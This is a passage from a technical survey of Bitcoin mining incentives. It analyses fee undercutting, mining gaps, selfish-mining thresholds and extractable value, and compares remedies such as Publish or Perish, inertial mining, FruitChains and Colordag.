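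Another possible remedy is to spread the fees over several blocks. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) proposes contracts that collect part of each block's fees and redistribute them to later miners. In the example above, suppose fees average 20 per block and miners pay 90% of them into a fund that pays 18 to the finder of every block. Extending the chain now earns 0.5 + 18, while a successful undercut earns 5.5 + 18. The share of petty-compliant power needed to make undercutting profitable rises from 9% to 79%.

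Under this remedy a miner keeps only a tenth of each fee, so she and a user can both gain by evading it. The user pays a small official fee and a larger sum to her privately, which the fund never receives. Finkbeiner, Najd and colleagues (2025), in *Time to be Selfless?!*, mention a cruder alternative, a cap on the number of high-fee payments in each block. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a high fee and revise the figure as the market changed. The cap would also delay some of the users willing to pay most for speed.

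### Switching off after each block

Without a subsidy, a miner may do best to stop mining just after a block has taken all the waiting fees, because she would be paying for electricity with nothing to win. She resumes once enough fees have arrived. This idle period is called a mining gap.

Carlsten and colleagues calculate its length for k identical machines. Time is measured in average block intervals, fees arrive at a rate of 1, and each machine costs p to run per interval. Let c be the effective power, the number of machines that would find blocks at the same average pace if they never stopped. Mining becomes worthwhile once the waiting fees reach cp, so all the machines are idle for a time cp and then run for 1 − cp on average. Since k machines running for that time do the work of c machines running throughout,

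k(1 − cp) = c, which gives c = k/(1 + pk).

With a constant reward of 1 per block, the network could keep up to 1/p machines running all the time. If the same number of machines depends on fees alone, c is half of k, and the network is idle for five minutes out of every ten. An attacker who has reasons to mine other than fees can keep mining during the idle time. By Kılıç and Akar's formula, she would need only a third of the total power to outpace the honest chain, instead of half.

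This calculation leaves out the queue and the cost of the machines. Kılıç and Akar include both, and find that expensive machines help to prevent gaps. Miners have to recover the purchase price, so fewer of them enter, and each machine then has a better chance of winning a block. This makes it worth running even when few fees are waiting. In the long run, a gap appears only if

running costs ÷ machine costs > (subsidy + fees always waiting) ÷ (extra fees arriving in ten minutes).

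Kılıç and Akar estimate the left side at about 1.5. The right side was 203 in 2026, but would be 0.29 without the subsidy. In their scenarios, the first gap appears in 2044 or 2056, or not before 2070 if fees measured in bitcoins keep falling. By 2070 the gap lasts about two and a half minutes per block, which would lower the share needed by an attacker who mines without interruption to 43%. If no miners entered or left after 2026, a gap would appear after the next one or two halvings unless bitcoin's price rose enough to compensate.

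Carlsten and colleagues concede that switching machines on and off every ten minutes may be impractical, though miners could instead mine another coin while they wait. Kılıç and Akar cite a study that found no deliberate idle periods in Bitcoin data from 2022 and 2023, which is consistent with their model's prediction.

A permanent subsidy would keep the machines running. Carlsten and colleagues recommend one to designers of new coins, and Monero and Dogecoin already have one. By Kılıç and Akar's condition, about 0.019 bitcoins per block would be enough to prevent a gap at 2026 fees and costs, or roughly 1,000 new bitcoins a year (0.005% of the existing supply). The inflation would be negligible, but Bitcoin's users would have to adopt an incompatible version of the software and give up the fixed limit on the number of coins. Such a small subsidy would also do little to raise total spending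 on security, which is a separate problem.

Deterring undercutters takes a larger subsidy. *Lattice* (2026), the design of a new coin, includes a permanent reward of 0.15 coins per block for this purpose. It assumes that a miner will replace the last block only if its fees exceed the next block's fees plus the subsidy. This is a rough guide, since a successful replacement also earns the subsidy. The chance of failing and losing the subsidy deters the miner, and that chance depends on how many other miners are petty compliant.

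### Hiding only the cheap blocks

With a constant subsidy, a selfish miner loses money until the difficulty falls. Carlsten and colleagues show that this initial loss disappears when fees are the only reward. When a block goes stale, its subsidy is lost, but its fees remain available to whoever mines the replacement. Miners therefore collect the same total fees each hour whatever the difficulty, and a miner who captures a larger share of them earns more from the start.

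A selfish miner's share of the fees can also be larger than her share of the blocks. When she has a long private lead, she alone is extending her branch, so her blocks take longer to find and each collects more fees. With 35% of the power and no other miners joining her branch in ties (γ = 0), Eyal and Sirer's strategy gives her 36.7% of the blocks but 37.4% of the fees. With a constant subsidy, the same miner needed about 15 weeks to break even.

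She can do better by looking at what each block is worth. If she finds a block seconds after the last one, it contains almost no fees, so she risks almost nothing by hiding it. If she finds one after an hour, it may be worth six ordinary blocks, and she should publish it at once. In Carlsten and colleagues' improved strategy, a miner with no private branch hides a new block only if its fees are below a cutoff β. A larger miner chooses a higher cutoff because she is more likely to find the next block before anyone else does.

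With the best cutoff, a miner with exactly a third of the power and γ = 0 earns about 38% of the fees, compared with about a third from plain selfish mining. The strategy also beats honest mining for a miner of any size, however badly connected. The incentive-compatibility threshold is therefore zero when there is no subsidy and every block clears the queue of pending transactions. However, Finkbeiner and colleagues note that the gain is barely noticeable for miners with less than 25% of the power.

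Petty-compliant miners make the problem worse by helping the selfish miner win ties. Her block is usually the older one because she found it first and withheld it, so it contains fewer fees and leaves more for the next miner. Petty-compliant miners therefore build on it even if they heard of the honest block first.

Finkbeiner and colleagues measure this effect in a review of 21 papers on selfish mining, only three of which had taken fees into account. They ran eleven published strategies, some of them combinations, through an extended version of Carlsten and colleagues' simulator. Each test consisted of 100 runs of 10,000 blocks, without a subsidy, a queue or network delays. The figures below are for γ = 0:

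| Setting, with fees only | Share of power at which withholding pays |
|---|---|
| One attacker, best of the published strategies tested | 31.5% |
| One attacker using plain selfish mining, 25% of power petty compliant | 26.5% |
| Two attackers using plain selfish mining, 25% petty compliant | 22% each |

The first figure, 31.5%, is only slightly below the 32.9% that applies with equal rewards. But it is not a safe limit for a network without a subsidy, because the strategies tested depend only on branch lengths and don't include Carlsten and colleagues' cutoff. The other two figures show that the remaining miners' behaviour can matter more than the attacker's choice of strategy.

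More petty-compliant power doesn't always help the attacker, though. When it rose from 25% to 50%, the thresholds for the existing strategies stayed the same or went up. Finkbeiner and colleagues treat the petty-compliant miners as a single party. The larger she is, the more likely she is to have found the competing block herself, in which case she has her own reward to protect.

### Extractable value and rare jackpots

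Steady fees produce moderate differences between blocks, but a surge in demand can produce much larger ones. On 22 August 2024, a service called Babylon began letting holders lock up bitcoins through on-chain transactions, up to a total of 1,000 bitcoins. Users competed to get in before the limit was reached. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2025), in *Selfish Mining Under General Stochastic Rewards*, report that fees jumped from 0.14 to 9.52 bitcoins between one block and the next. Fees averaged 9.64 bitcoins for seven blocks and then returned to normal.

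Suppose that at the end of such a rush, the latest block holds 9.64 bitcoins in fees and only 0.02 are waiting. A miner can earn about 3.15 bitcoins, including the subsidy, by extending that block, or almost 12.8 by replacing it and leaving slightly more than 0.02 in fees for the next miner. Undercutting is profitable if about a quarter of the mining power is petty compliant, compared with the 99% needed on an ordinary day. The present subsidy therefore offers much less protection against a rare block with very high fees than average fees suggest.

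The Babylon users paid their miners through fees. A miner can also profit from choosing which payments enter her block and in what order, and this profit is called extractable value. If she sees a large order to buy a token on an exchange that runs on the blockchain, she can place her own purchase ahead of it, let the order push up the price, and then sell at once. If the price on that exchange differs from the price elsewhere, she can put her own trade first and keep the difference. Bahrani and colleagues point out that such a difference may vanish before she finds a block, so extractable value doesn't simply accumulate with time as fees from waiting payments do.

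The sums can far exceed the protocol's own rewards and penalties. In April 2023, an attacker exploited a software flaw to gain access to other people's trades on Ethereum, where participants put up a deposit instead of mining. Bahrani and colleagues report a profit of $20 million against a penalty of one ether, or about $2,600. Ethereum's developers have since fixed the flaw.

To include rewards of this kind, Bahrani and colleagues give a block found a time t after its parent the value

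R(t) = C + t + E·X,

where C is the subsidy, t stands for steadily arriving fees, and E is a large extra reward. X is 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise. The attacker uses a cutoff strategy against honest miners. The difficulty has already adjusted, so the results describe long-run income. Her threshold depends on which rewards are available:

| Rewards | Threshold if γ = 0 | Threshold if γ = ½ |
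|---|---|---|
| Subsidy only | 33% | 25% |
| Subsidy and steady fees | 26% | 18% |
| Subsidy, steady fees and rare large rewards | 18% | 9% |

Rare rewards lower the threshold for profitable withholding because most blocks don't contain one. The attacker can hide an ordinary block at little risk and publish a valuable one immediately. If rare rewards were her only income, withholding would be profitable with any share of the mining power, and noticeably so above about 10%.

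Bahrani and colleagues present the combined reward as a realistic picture of Bitcoin today, but their figures assume that all three parts are equally large on average. Ordinary fees are below 1% of income, so the thresholds of 18% and 9% apply to a possible future. The model may also understate the danger of predictable rewards, because an attacker who knows when a popular sale will begin could start a private branch beforehand.

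Using machine learning to search for good strategies leads to a similar conclusion. Finkbeiner and colleagues report that WeRLman, a program that does this, found a threshold as low as 23% when occasional payments carried very high fees. According to *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024), the threshold in that study falls further with each halving.

One proposal is to destroy fees so that miners have less to compete for. In a forum discussion of Lee's *Bitcoin After Block Rewards* (2026), a participant called Sho suggested combining a permanent subsidy with a rule like Ethereum's, under which the network burns a base fee and the miner receives only a priority tip. Burning fees evens out miners' income but removes the part that was supposed to replace the subsidy. The network would then have to issue new coins indefinitely, and coin holders would bear the cost of security that users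 now partly pay for through fees.

Burning fees would not have removed the rush for Babylon either. Users who wanted to be first would have offered higher tips, which would still have gone to the miner. Extractable value is even harder to remove. A miner who buys a token before a customer and sells it afterwards profits from the trade itself, so there is no fee for the protocol to burn. Her trades can't be reliably distinguished from anyone else's, since she can make them from a new address. As long as the order of payments is worth money and one miner chooses it, some blocks will be worth much more than others, even if every official reward is the same.

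## Changing how miners choose between competing branches

The least disruptive remedies for selfish mining leave Bitcoin's blocks and rewards unchanged and alter only the fork-choice rule, which a miner uses to choose which competing branch to extend. Each miner applies this rule in her own software, so a new rule doesn't invalidate existing blocks. But nobody can check which rule she uses, so she will adopt a new one only if it is in her interest.

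### Three ways to break a tie

Bitcoin miners normally extend whichever of two equally long branches reached them first. Under this first-seen rule, the tie share γ depends on how quickly the attacker hears of other blocks and spreads her own. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random instead, which fixes γ at ½ no matter how well connected she is.

The random rule protects the network from a well-connected attacker but helps a badly connected one, who would otherwise lose nearly every tie. It also makes honest miners more likely to work on different branches. *Model Checking Bitcoin and other Proof-of-Work Consensus Protocols* (DiGiacomo-Castillo, 2020) tested the rule by simulating a selfish miner. Under the random rule, honest miners were less likely to fall short of their fair share of blocks but more likely to disagree about the blockchain's history.

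Miners could also extend whichever block is newest. A selfish miner's hidden block is usually older than the honest block it competes with, so she would lose the ties her strategy depends on. But this rule makes another attack profitable. When someone else publishes a block, she can ignore it and work on a replacement at the same height. If she finds the next block, everyone switches to it because it is newer, and the original goes stale. If someone else finds the next block, she accepts the original and tries to replace the new one. She loses nothing by trying, because her chance of finding a block is the same either way.

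If blocks travel instantly and all the others follow the rule, she keeps every block she finds and the others lose a fraction α of theirs. Her share of the chain is

α / (α + (1 − α)²),

which is 11.0% for a miner with 10% of the power. The next table uses Sakurai and colleagues' two tie parameters, γ⁺ for ties in which the honest miners catch up with the attacker and γ⁻ for ties in which she catches up with them.

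| Tie-breaking rule | γ⁺ | γ⁻ | Share of power at which deviating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-seen, attacker always slower than her rivals | 0 | 0 | 32.9% |
| First-seen, attacker always faster | 1 | 0 | Any |
| Random | ½ | ½ | 23.2% |
| Newest block | 0 | 1 | Any |

The last row assumes that the finder of the original block also abandons it. If miner B found the block and instead keeps working on it, as self-interest suggests, B wins the tie with a probability equal to B's share of the mining power, and replacing B's block is profitable only for a miner with more power than B.

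### Freshness Preferred

To favour the newest block, miners need to know how old each block is. The miner who finds a block writes its timestamp, so a selfish miner could date her block a few minutes ahead and hide it until then. Heilman (2014), in *One Weird Trick to Stop Selfish Miners*, calls this slothful mining.

His own rule, Freshness Preferred, relies on a random beacon, a public source that issues a new unpredictable number at regular intervals. Every block includes the latest number. Miners can't postdate a block because they don't know future numbers. They also can't update the number in a hidden block without redoing the proof of work, because the change would alter the block's hash.

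Two blocks from the same interval look equally fresh. For a beacon that issues a number every t seconds, Heilman uses

γ = 1 − e^(−(1 − α)t/600),

which is the chance that the honest miners find a block within t seconds. The formula in effect gives the attacker every tie in which the honest block appears that soon. The American standards agency NIST ran a beacon with a 60-second interval, for which γ is about 0.07 and the selfish-mining threshold is 32%. With a ten-minute interval, the threshold would be about 24%, slightly worse than with random tie-breaking.

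The beacon's operator could help an attacker by giving her numbers in advance. Heilman argues that this conspiracy would be hard to keep secret, and estimates that the threshold would still be 30% if she could forge timestamps. That estimate assumes that she sends and receives blocks instantly while honest blocks take 100 seconds to spread.

These thresholds apply to Eyal and Sirer's strategy, but an attacker can use a different one. Biçer and Küpçü (2020) describe two attacks on Freshness Preferred that benefit a rational miner of any size. Oracle mining requires forgeable timestamps, but Bold mining works even if an authority issues the timestamps. Their alternative rule, Fortis, needs no authority and protects honest miners against all known attacks of this type by a miner with less than 27% of the mining power.

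According to *Timestamp Manipulation* (2025), some miners falsified their timestamps for profit on Ethereum for about two years, while the network still used proof of work.

Early adopters of Freshness Preferred would also tend to lose ties against miners who followed the old rule. Heilman therefore suggests that miners first add the beacon's numbers to their blocks, and change how they break ties only once more than half of the blocks over 30 days contain such numbers. However, a number in a block doesn't prove that its miner will favour fresh blocks, and a petty-compliant miner would still pick whichever branch pays her more.

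### Who gains when blocks travel faster

Tie-breaking also affects miners who never withhold a block, because it determines how much a slow connection costs them. Maeda and colleagues calculate each miner's reward when everyone is honest but blocks take time to travel. Under the first-seen rule, her gain or loss relative to a fair share is approximately

(2 × the network's average delay − her average delay in receiving blocks − her average delay in sending them) ÷ the block interval,

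where the averages give more weight to miners with more hash power.

A miner therefore earns nothing by relaying other miners' blocks. If she helps miner B's block reach miner C sooner, she reduces the network's average delay but not her own. Fewer of B's and C's blocks go stale, so her share falls. The same is true under the random and newest-block rules, and in Maeda and colleagues' model it is an equilibrium for no miner to relay anyone else's blocks. Relaying also uses bandwidth, which further discourages it. However, non-mining nodes also relay blocks in Bitcoin. In the Bitcoin-like network that Maeda and colleagues simulate, only 1,000 of the 24,000 nodes mine.

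Miners do have reasons to send their own blocks quickly and to receive those of others, and these reasons are strongest under the first-seen rule:

- With first-seen tie-breaking, every miner with less than half of the power gains by sending and receiving faster.
- With random tie-breaking, this is certain only for miners with up to a third. A miner with more than a third who faces many tiny rivals would earn more by delaying her own blocks.
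- If the newest block wins, every miner below one half still gains by sending her blocks faster. But she gains by receiving a block sooner only if its finder is larger than she is.

Suppose five miners have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the mining power. If the newest block wins, the two largest miners gain by ignoring each incoming block for a short time, since they might find a newer block to replace it. This is a mild form of the replacement attack above.

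The first-seen rule is also the least fair to miners with slow connections. Maeda and colleagues cite an average delay in Bitcoin of about 3.5 seconds when measured directly, but only 0.09 seconds when inferred from the fork rate. Large miners have more influence on the second figure, so they probably exchange blocks much faster than small ones do. Suppose five equal pools have nearly all of the mining power and an average delay of 0.09 seconds, while a very small miner needs 3.5 seconds to send or receive a block. By Maeda and colleagues' formulas, she loses about 1.1% of her income under the first-seen rule and 0.7% under either of the other rules. A rule that penalises delay more gives her a stronger reason to buy a better connection, but she also loses more if she can't afford one.

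If all delays were equal, the choice of rule would not affect rewards. The calculation treats each pool as a single miner and leaves out deliberate withholding of blocks, so it does not show which rule is best against an attacker.

### Publish or Perish

A tie-breaking rule has no effect when the attacker's branch is longer. In *Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*, tevador objected to relying on such rules for this reason when Monero's developers were looking for a defence against Qubic. A miner with more than a quarter of the mining power can often get ahead of the honest miners and win without a tie.

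The proposal, which Coinspeaker's *Monero Developers Discuss ‘Publish or Perish’ Proposal to Mitigate Qubic Attacks* dates to 27 August 2025, adapts a rule from Zhang and Preneel's *Publish or Perish* (2017). Miners compare branches by weight instead of length:

- A block is late if it arrives more than D seconds after another block of the same height. Late blocks add no weight. Each node measures only the time between two arrivals, so the nodes' clocks don't have to agree.
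- A miner can include a link to a competing block one height below her own. The link adds weight to her branch.
- Miners extend the heaviest branch and choose at random if the weights are equal.
- If one branch is at least k blocks longer than the other, miners follow it whatever the weights.

For Monero, tevador suggested D = 5 seconds and k = 3, with a fixed rule in place of the random choice.

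Suppose an attacker has three hidden blocks. The honest miners find one block and, a few minutes later, a second. Under the longest-chain rule, the attacker publishes her three blocks and wins. Under Publish or Perish, the result depends on what she did with her first block.

Suppose a selfish miner has three blocks and the honest miners have two. If she kept her first block hidden until the second honest block appeared, it is late and adds no weight. Her other two blocks count if she publishes them within five seconds of the second honest block, so the branches tie at 2. If she instead published her first block as soon as the first honest one appeared, it counts, but the honest miners can link to it in their second block. It then adds weight to both branches, and they tie at 3. She has to rely on luck in either case, because a block that she hides until a rival appears counts for neither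 branch or for both.

A large attacker can still profit under the rule. Zhang and Preneel computed the attacker's best strategy, and tevador quotes their result for a miner with 48% of the mining power. The miner would receive about 64% of the rewards, a third more than its fair share, compared with about 88% under the present rule.

Choosing D and k involves trade-offs. If D is shorter than the time an honest block needs to cross the network, some nodes will treat honest blocks as late. If it is longer, the attacker has more time to react. She might also release a block close to the deadline so that only some nodes receive it in time, which would make honest miners disagree about the weights. A larger k makes it harder for her to win by length alone, but after a failure splits the network, the two sides may take longer to agree on one chain.

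### Inertial mining

Mueller-Frank and colleagues propose a rule under which miners ignore a rival branch until it has a large lead. Their rule, inertial mining, has one parameter, a whole number I:

- As long as there is a single public chain, miners extend it.
- If there are several branches and the longest is at least I blocks longer than the next longest, everyone switches to it.
- Otherwise, miners stay on the branch they were already extending. If that branch has itself split, a shared random signal sends them all the same way.
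- Miners publish every block immediately.

If everyone follows this rule and blocks travel instantly, no forks occur, and miners behave exactly as Nakamoto intended. The rule makes a difference only after someone has deviated. Miners could adopt it without changing Bitcoin's block format and could derive the random signal from the chain itself. *Inertial Mining*, an earlier draft by Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz, adds that their result still holds if miners compare accumulated work instead of length.

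The theorem states that if every miner has less than half of the hash power, inertial mining is an equilibrium for any sufficiently large I. Each miner's long-run share of the chain then equals her share of the hash power. No rule can have a threshold above one half in this game.

Suppose a miner with 35% of the mining power has hidden two blocks when the others find one. She publishes both immediately. If I = 1, everyone switches to her branch, as they would under the longest-chain rule, and the honest block goes stale.

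If I = 5, a lead of one block is too small. The other miners were all working on the block where the two branches split, so they aren't yet committed to either branch, and the random signal determines which one they choose. Half the time they join her branch. Otherwise they stay with the honest block, and she must increase her lead from one block to five alone. Her chance of ever doing so is (0.35/0.65)⁴, or 8.4%.

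| Her hidden blocks when the others find one | Result if I = 1 | Result if I = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Even chance; if she loses, a 54% chance of winning later | Even chance; if she loses, a 4.5% chance of winning later |
| Two | Certain win | Even chance; if she loses, an 8.4% chance of winning later |
| Six | Certain win | Certain win |

She could have published her two blocks before the others found theirs and kept both for certain. By waiting when I = 5, she loses almost one of her own blocks on average and destroys only about half of a rival block. She would win outright with six hidden blocks, but after finding the first two, she has only a 1.5% chance of finding four more in a row.

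### Why no other deviation pays

The proof has to rule out every possible strategy, not just this one. It does this by assigning each honest block that drops out of the longest chain to one of the deviator's blocks.

The other miners follow the same rule and see the same random signal, so the proof can treat them as one miner. Each block they find is higher than their previous one, and no two honest blocks have the same height. If an honest block drops out, the block that takes its place must therefore be one that the deviator withheld or built away from the honest miners' branch. The proof charges the loss to that block. (In a long run of such blocks, it charges losses beyond a certain height to the first block of the run.)

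Let α be the deviator's share of the power. Each block she finds scores 1 − α if it ends up in the longest chain, plus α for every honest block charged to it. A block that she mines honestly scores 1 − α, so she can gain only if her other blocks average more than that. If she withholds a block, the others can come to build on it in three ways:

- She also finds the next block and publishes both before the others find a rival. This has a probability of at most α, and the withheld block scores 1 − α because it hasn't replaced anything.
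- The others find a rival block, but hers wins the random choice. This has a probability of at most (1 − α)/2, and she scores at most 1, for saving her block and displacing theirs.
- She gets so far ahead that the others switch. The larger I is, the less likely this becomes.

Her expected score is therefore at most

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)/2 = (1 − α)(α + ½),

plus terms that become negligible when I is large. If α is below one half, α + ½ is below 1, so the total is less than the 1 − α she would get from honest mining. With 35% of the power, she would score at most about 0.55 instead of 0.65. The same argument covers blocks that she publishes on the wrong branch.

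Mueller-Frank and colleagues don't calculate how large I must be, but they conjecture that a practical value is enough unless the largest miner's share of the power is extremely close to one half. The final inequality in their proof implies that an I of at least 16 is safe if the largest miner has 25% of the power, and at least about 80 if she has 35%. Eighty blocks take more than half a day, but the bounds in the proof are loose, so a much smaller I may be enough.

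The theorem covers only one deviator at a time, so I has to be large enough for the combined share of any group that might cooperate. It also doesn't rule out other equilibria, including those in which the largest miner owns the whole chain. The model assumes that every block pays the same, so in practice petty-compliant miners may still leave their branch for one with more unclaimed fees.

### Network splits and new nodes

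The model doesn't include network outages. Mueller-Frank and colleagues believe their approach would survive outages but haven't proved it. They acknowledge that waiting for a lead of I would be inefficient after a brief outage, which usually produces a fork of only one block. For such forks they suggest choosing a branch at random, and they believe the proof would still apply.

They don't work out what happens after a longer split, but we can infer it from the rule. Suppose an outage divides the hash power into two equal halves, and when the connection returns, one branch has ten new blocks and the other has eight. Under the longest-chain rule, the miners on the shorter branch would switch immediately. With I = 5, both sides would keep extending their own branches until one led by five. This would take another 21 blocks on average, or three and a half hours, during which a payment might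 be confirmed on one branch but not on the other.

The delay grows quickly with I. If I = 80 and the branches were equally long when the connection returned, two sides with equal mining power would take an average of 6,400 blocks, or 44 days, to reunite. If one side had 60% of the power, they would still take nearly three days. In practice, the operators of large pools would probably agree on a branch much sooner, as they did in March 2013, but the network would then depend on their agreement.

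A related problem is how new nodes would choose a branch. A node joining Bitcoin today can compare all the branches it receives and choose the one with the most work, without knowing what happened earlier. Under inertial mining, the branch that miners are extending may depend on which one they were on before. The model's miners are all present from the start, so it doesn't specify how a newcomer should choose.

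A newcomer could follow the longest branch. With I = 5, however, an attacker whose branch was up to four blocks ahead could attract every newcomer while the established miners ignored it. The attacker would also mislead merchants whose software still followed the longest branch. A newcomer could instead wait until one branch had a lead of I, or ask someone she trusted which branch to use. A node that has been offline has a similar problem under Publish or Perish, because it can't tell which blocks were late, but the uncertainty ends once one branch is k blocks longer.

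## Changing which work is recorded and rewarded

A fork-choice rule determines which blocks stay in the main chain. A protocol can also change what miners earn for blocks that don't, or pay for smaller pieces of work that are harder to erase. These changes affect the block format or the rules for issuing coins, so every node would need new software.

### What any reward rule can achieve

Bitcoin pays the whole reward for a block to its finder, so a miner's expected reward is proportional to her hash power. To find out whether another rule could do better, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, start from four properties that a designer might want:

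- Symmetry: a miner's reward depends on her hash power and not on her name.
- Budget balance: the miners together receive exactly the full reward.
- Sybil-proofness: a miner can't gain by posing as several miners.
- Collusion-proofness: miners can't all gain by merging and sharing the proceeds in proportion to their power.

If miners care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only one with all four properties.

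Suppose a designer wants to help small miners and pays each miner in proportion to the square root of its hash power. Miner A has 64 machines and miner B has 36. The square roots are 8 and 6, so A gets 57% of the reward and B gets 43%. But A can register every machine under a different name. A then counts as 64 miners with one machine each, and its share rises to 64/70, or 91%. If B does the same, A gets 64% and B gets 36%, which match their shares of the hash power.

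A rule based on squares has the opposite fault because it rewards merging. Four equal miners would each get a quarter of the reward, but if two of them merged, they would together get 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or two thirds.

The proof considers both merging and splitting. In a network of m miners with one machine each, symmetry and budget balance give each miner 1/m of the reward. Suppose instead that one miner owns h of the m machines. If the rule paid her more than h/m, h separate owners would gain by merging. If it paid her less, she would gain by splitting into h separate miners. She must therefore get exactly h/m, and the same argument applies to each additional large miner.

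Leshno and Strack reached a similar result in *Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem* (2020). They conclude that if a protocol keeps miners anonymous and ensures that they gain nothing by merging or inventing identities, it must pay them as Bitcoin does.

The result changes if miners dislike risk. Suppose a reward's value to a miner grows with the square root of its size, and two miners each have a 1% chance of winning a whole block. If they merge, each has a 2% chance of winning half a block, which is worth 41% more to her than a 1% chance of winning a whole one. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule that pays a single winner can prevent such mergers without losing another of the properties. This helps explain why most Bitcoin miners belong to pools.

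The remedy is to divide each reward among many miners. The network can collect many solutions to an easier puzzle, estimate each miner's hash power from them, and pay her accordingly. The protocol itself would then spread rewards among miners as a mining pool does.

Chen and colleagues consider one block at a time and ignore the possibility that miners delay publishing their solutions. But the network can only estimate hash power from recorded work, and a selfish miner profits by keeping other miners' work out of the record.

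### Work that survives a reorganisation

FruitChains, which Pass and Shi proposed in 2017, makes work harder to erase. Miners search simultaneously for ordinary blocks and for fruits, which are solutions to an easier puzzle. Each fruit contains payments and refers to an earlier block. Any later block within a fixed distance of that earlier block can record the fruit. Miners earn rewards for their fruits, and the blocks put the fruits in order.

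Suppose the window is 20 blocks, a fruit points to block 100, and block 103 records it. If a selfish miner replaces block 103, the fruit drops out of the chain, but any block up to 120 can record it again. To erase it permanently, she has to keep it out of every block until the window closes. The window also stops her from saving up fruits for weeks and releasing them all at once.

Aumayr and colleagues restate the fairness guarantee. Take any group of honest miners with a fraction φ of the hash power. In every sufficiently long run of fruits, the group has at least

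(1 − δ)φ

of them, except with negligible probability. The designer can make δ as small as she likes. If δ is 1%, honest miners with 70% of the power get at least 69.3% of the fruits, which leaves at most 30.7% for a coalition with 30%. Honest mining is therefore an ε-equilibrium.

A small δ requires a long run. Aumayr and colleagues prove the same guarantee for a closely related protocol, and their proof requires a run of at least 170k/δ blocks, where k is the number of recent blocks that miners may still disagree about. Even with k = 6 and δ = 10%, this is 10,200 blocks, or about ten weeks at Bitcoin's pace. They also estimate that the window for recording fruits would have to last a few days, which is too long for everyday payments.

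Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2023) object in *Colordag* that even a tiny gain matters if the deviation carries no risk. A miner who records only her own fruits loses nothing, and she has a small chance of increasing her share if an ignored fruit expires. With a window of 102 blocks, a miner with 30% of the power would have to find all 102 to make a fruit expire by herself, which is practically impossible. But if all miners did this, one with 0.1% of the power would have only a 10% chance of finding a block in time to record a given fruit. If all miners were that small, most fruits would expire and few payments would go through.

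### Paying for stale work or penalising it

With a short window, FruitChains also protects the attacker. If her hidden branch loses, later blocks can still record the fruits she found, so the failed attack reduces her rewards only slightly.

Other protocols that pay for stale work have the same difficulty. When Ethereum used proof of work, it paid for some stale blocks, called uncles. This compensated honest miners whose blocks arrived late, but also selfish miners who lost a race. Reward splitting instead divides a single reward equally among competing blocks at the same height, while Colordag is stricter and pays for none of them.

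We can compare these rules by applying them to the same attack. Suppose a miner with 30% of the mining power uses Eyal and Sirer's strategy, and half of the honest power mines on her branch when there is a tie (γ = ½). For every 1,000 blocks found, the chain grows by 788 blocks, and 212 of the new heights have two blocks, one hers and one an honest miner's. The table assumes that the chain eventually records every stale block and that the difficulty has adjusted. Total income would be 100 if everyone were honest.

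| Rule for two blocks at the same height | Her income | Others' income | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest, so there are none | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| The winner gets the reward (Bitcoin) | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| The loser gets an extra half reward | 35 | 78 | 31% |
| The two split one reward | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Neither is paid, and the difficulty depends on paid blocks | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Neither is paid, and the difficulty depends on the whole chain | 11 | 62 | 15% |

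The extra half reward lowers the attacker's share but raises her income, because the network issues more coins. Splitting or cancelling the reward makes this attack unprofitable by either measure and makes γ irrelevant, since she gets the same amount from a contested height whichever block wins. A different strategy could still be profitable, so these figures are not thresholds.

Penalties can fall on honest miners, because the network can't tell which of two competing blocks is honest. In *Lay Down the Common Metrics* (2019), Zhang and Preneel describe the designer's dilemma as a choice between rewarding the bad and punishing the good. They computed an attacker's best strategy against several designs and found that reward splitting resisted selfish mining and double-spending better than Bitcoin when γ = ½. But it was more vulnerable to feather-forking, in which a miner threatens to fork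 away any block that contains a certain payment. Under Bitcoin's rule, an honest miner who includes the payment loses her reward only if the censor wins the race, whereas with reward splitting she loses half of it even if the censor only produces a competing block.

Aumayr and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-block windows and an average of one fruit per block. A miner with 38% of the mining power could collect more than half of the rewards under Bitcoin or FruitChains, but only 40% under reward splitting. For double-spending, they assumed that a successful attack earns three block rewards for each block reversed. A miner with up to 30% of the power gained nothing from double-spending under Bitcoin or reward splitting, but gained under FruitChains. However, FruitChains limited the damage from censorship best when the attacker had less than 25% of the power.

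Proportional reward splitting divides the reward for each height according to the hash power on each side. A miner needs more than 38% of the hash power to profit from deviating, compared with 35% under ordinary reward splitting. With a window of three blocks instead of six, the threshold falls to 33%.

These figures assume that the network knows every miner's exact hash power. In practice it would estimate the shares from lower-difficulty solutions, called workshares. Aumayr and colleagues calculate that when the attacker has 15% of the power, the network needs about 6,000 workshares per block for an estimate within 3%, with a one-in-ten chance of a larger error. These workshares would add 469 kilobytes to every block. A thousand workshares would add only 79 kilobytes, but the error could then reach about 7%.

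Miners also need a reason to record stale work. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's proposal to count stale blocks when adjusting the difficulty relies on miners to include them, but *MAD-DAG* (Bar-Zur, Tamar and Eyal, 2025) points out that miners would do better to leave them out, because including them makes the puzzle harder.

### Colordag

In Colordag, a block can refer to several earlier blocks. An honest miner refers to every block that has no successor yet, so both sides of a fork remain in the record. The blocks form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which no path of links leads back to the block where it started.

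The protocol has to penalise deliberate forks without punishing honest miners for slow connections. It therefore gives each block a colour computed from its hash, which nobody can predict before finding the block. It penalises a fork only if the competing blocks have the same colour. With 100 colours, two honest miners who find blocks at almost the same time have a 1% chance of a penalty.

The protocol calculates rewards separately for each colour:

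1. It finds the longest path through the blocks of that colour.
2. It ignores any block that isn't on this path or on one that differs from it by fewer than N blocks. Otherwise, a miner could publish a rival to a year-old block and cancel its reward.
3. If two of the remaining blocks are at the same height, neither earns anything. All the others earn one unit.

An attacker has to give up one of her own blocks for each honest block whose reward she cancels. Suppose she would have a rewarded blocks and the others b, and she cancels x on each side. Her share becomes

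(a − x)/(a + b − 2x).

If a miner has 30 blocks, the others have 70, and each side loses 10, her share falls from 30% to 25%. Her share falls because 10 blocks are a larger fraction of her total than of theirs.

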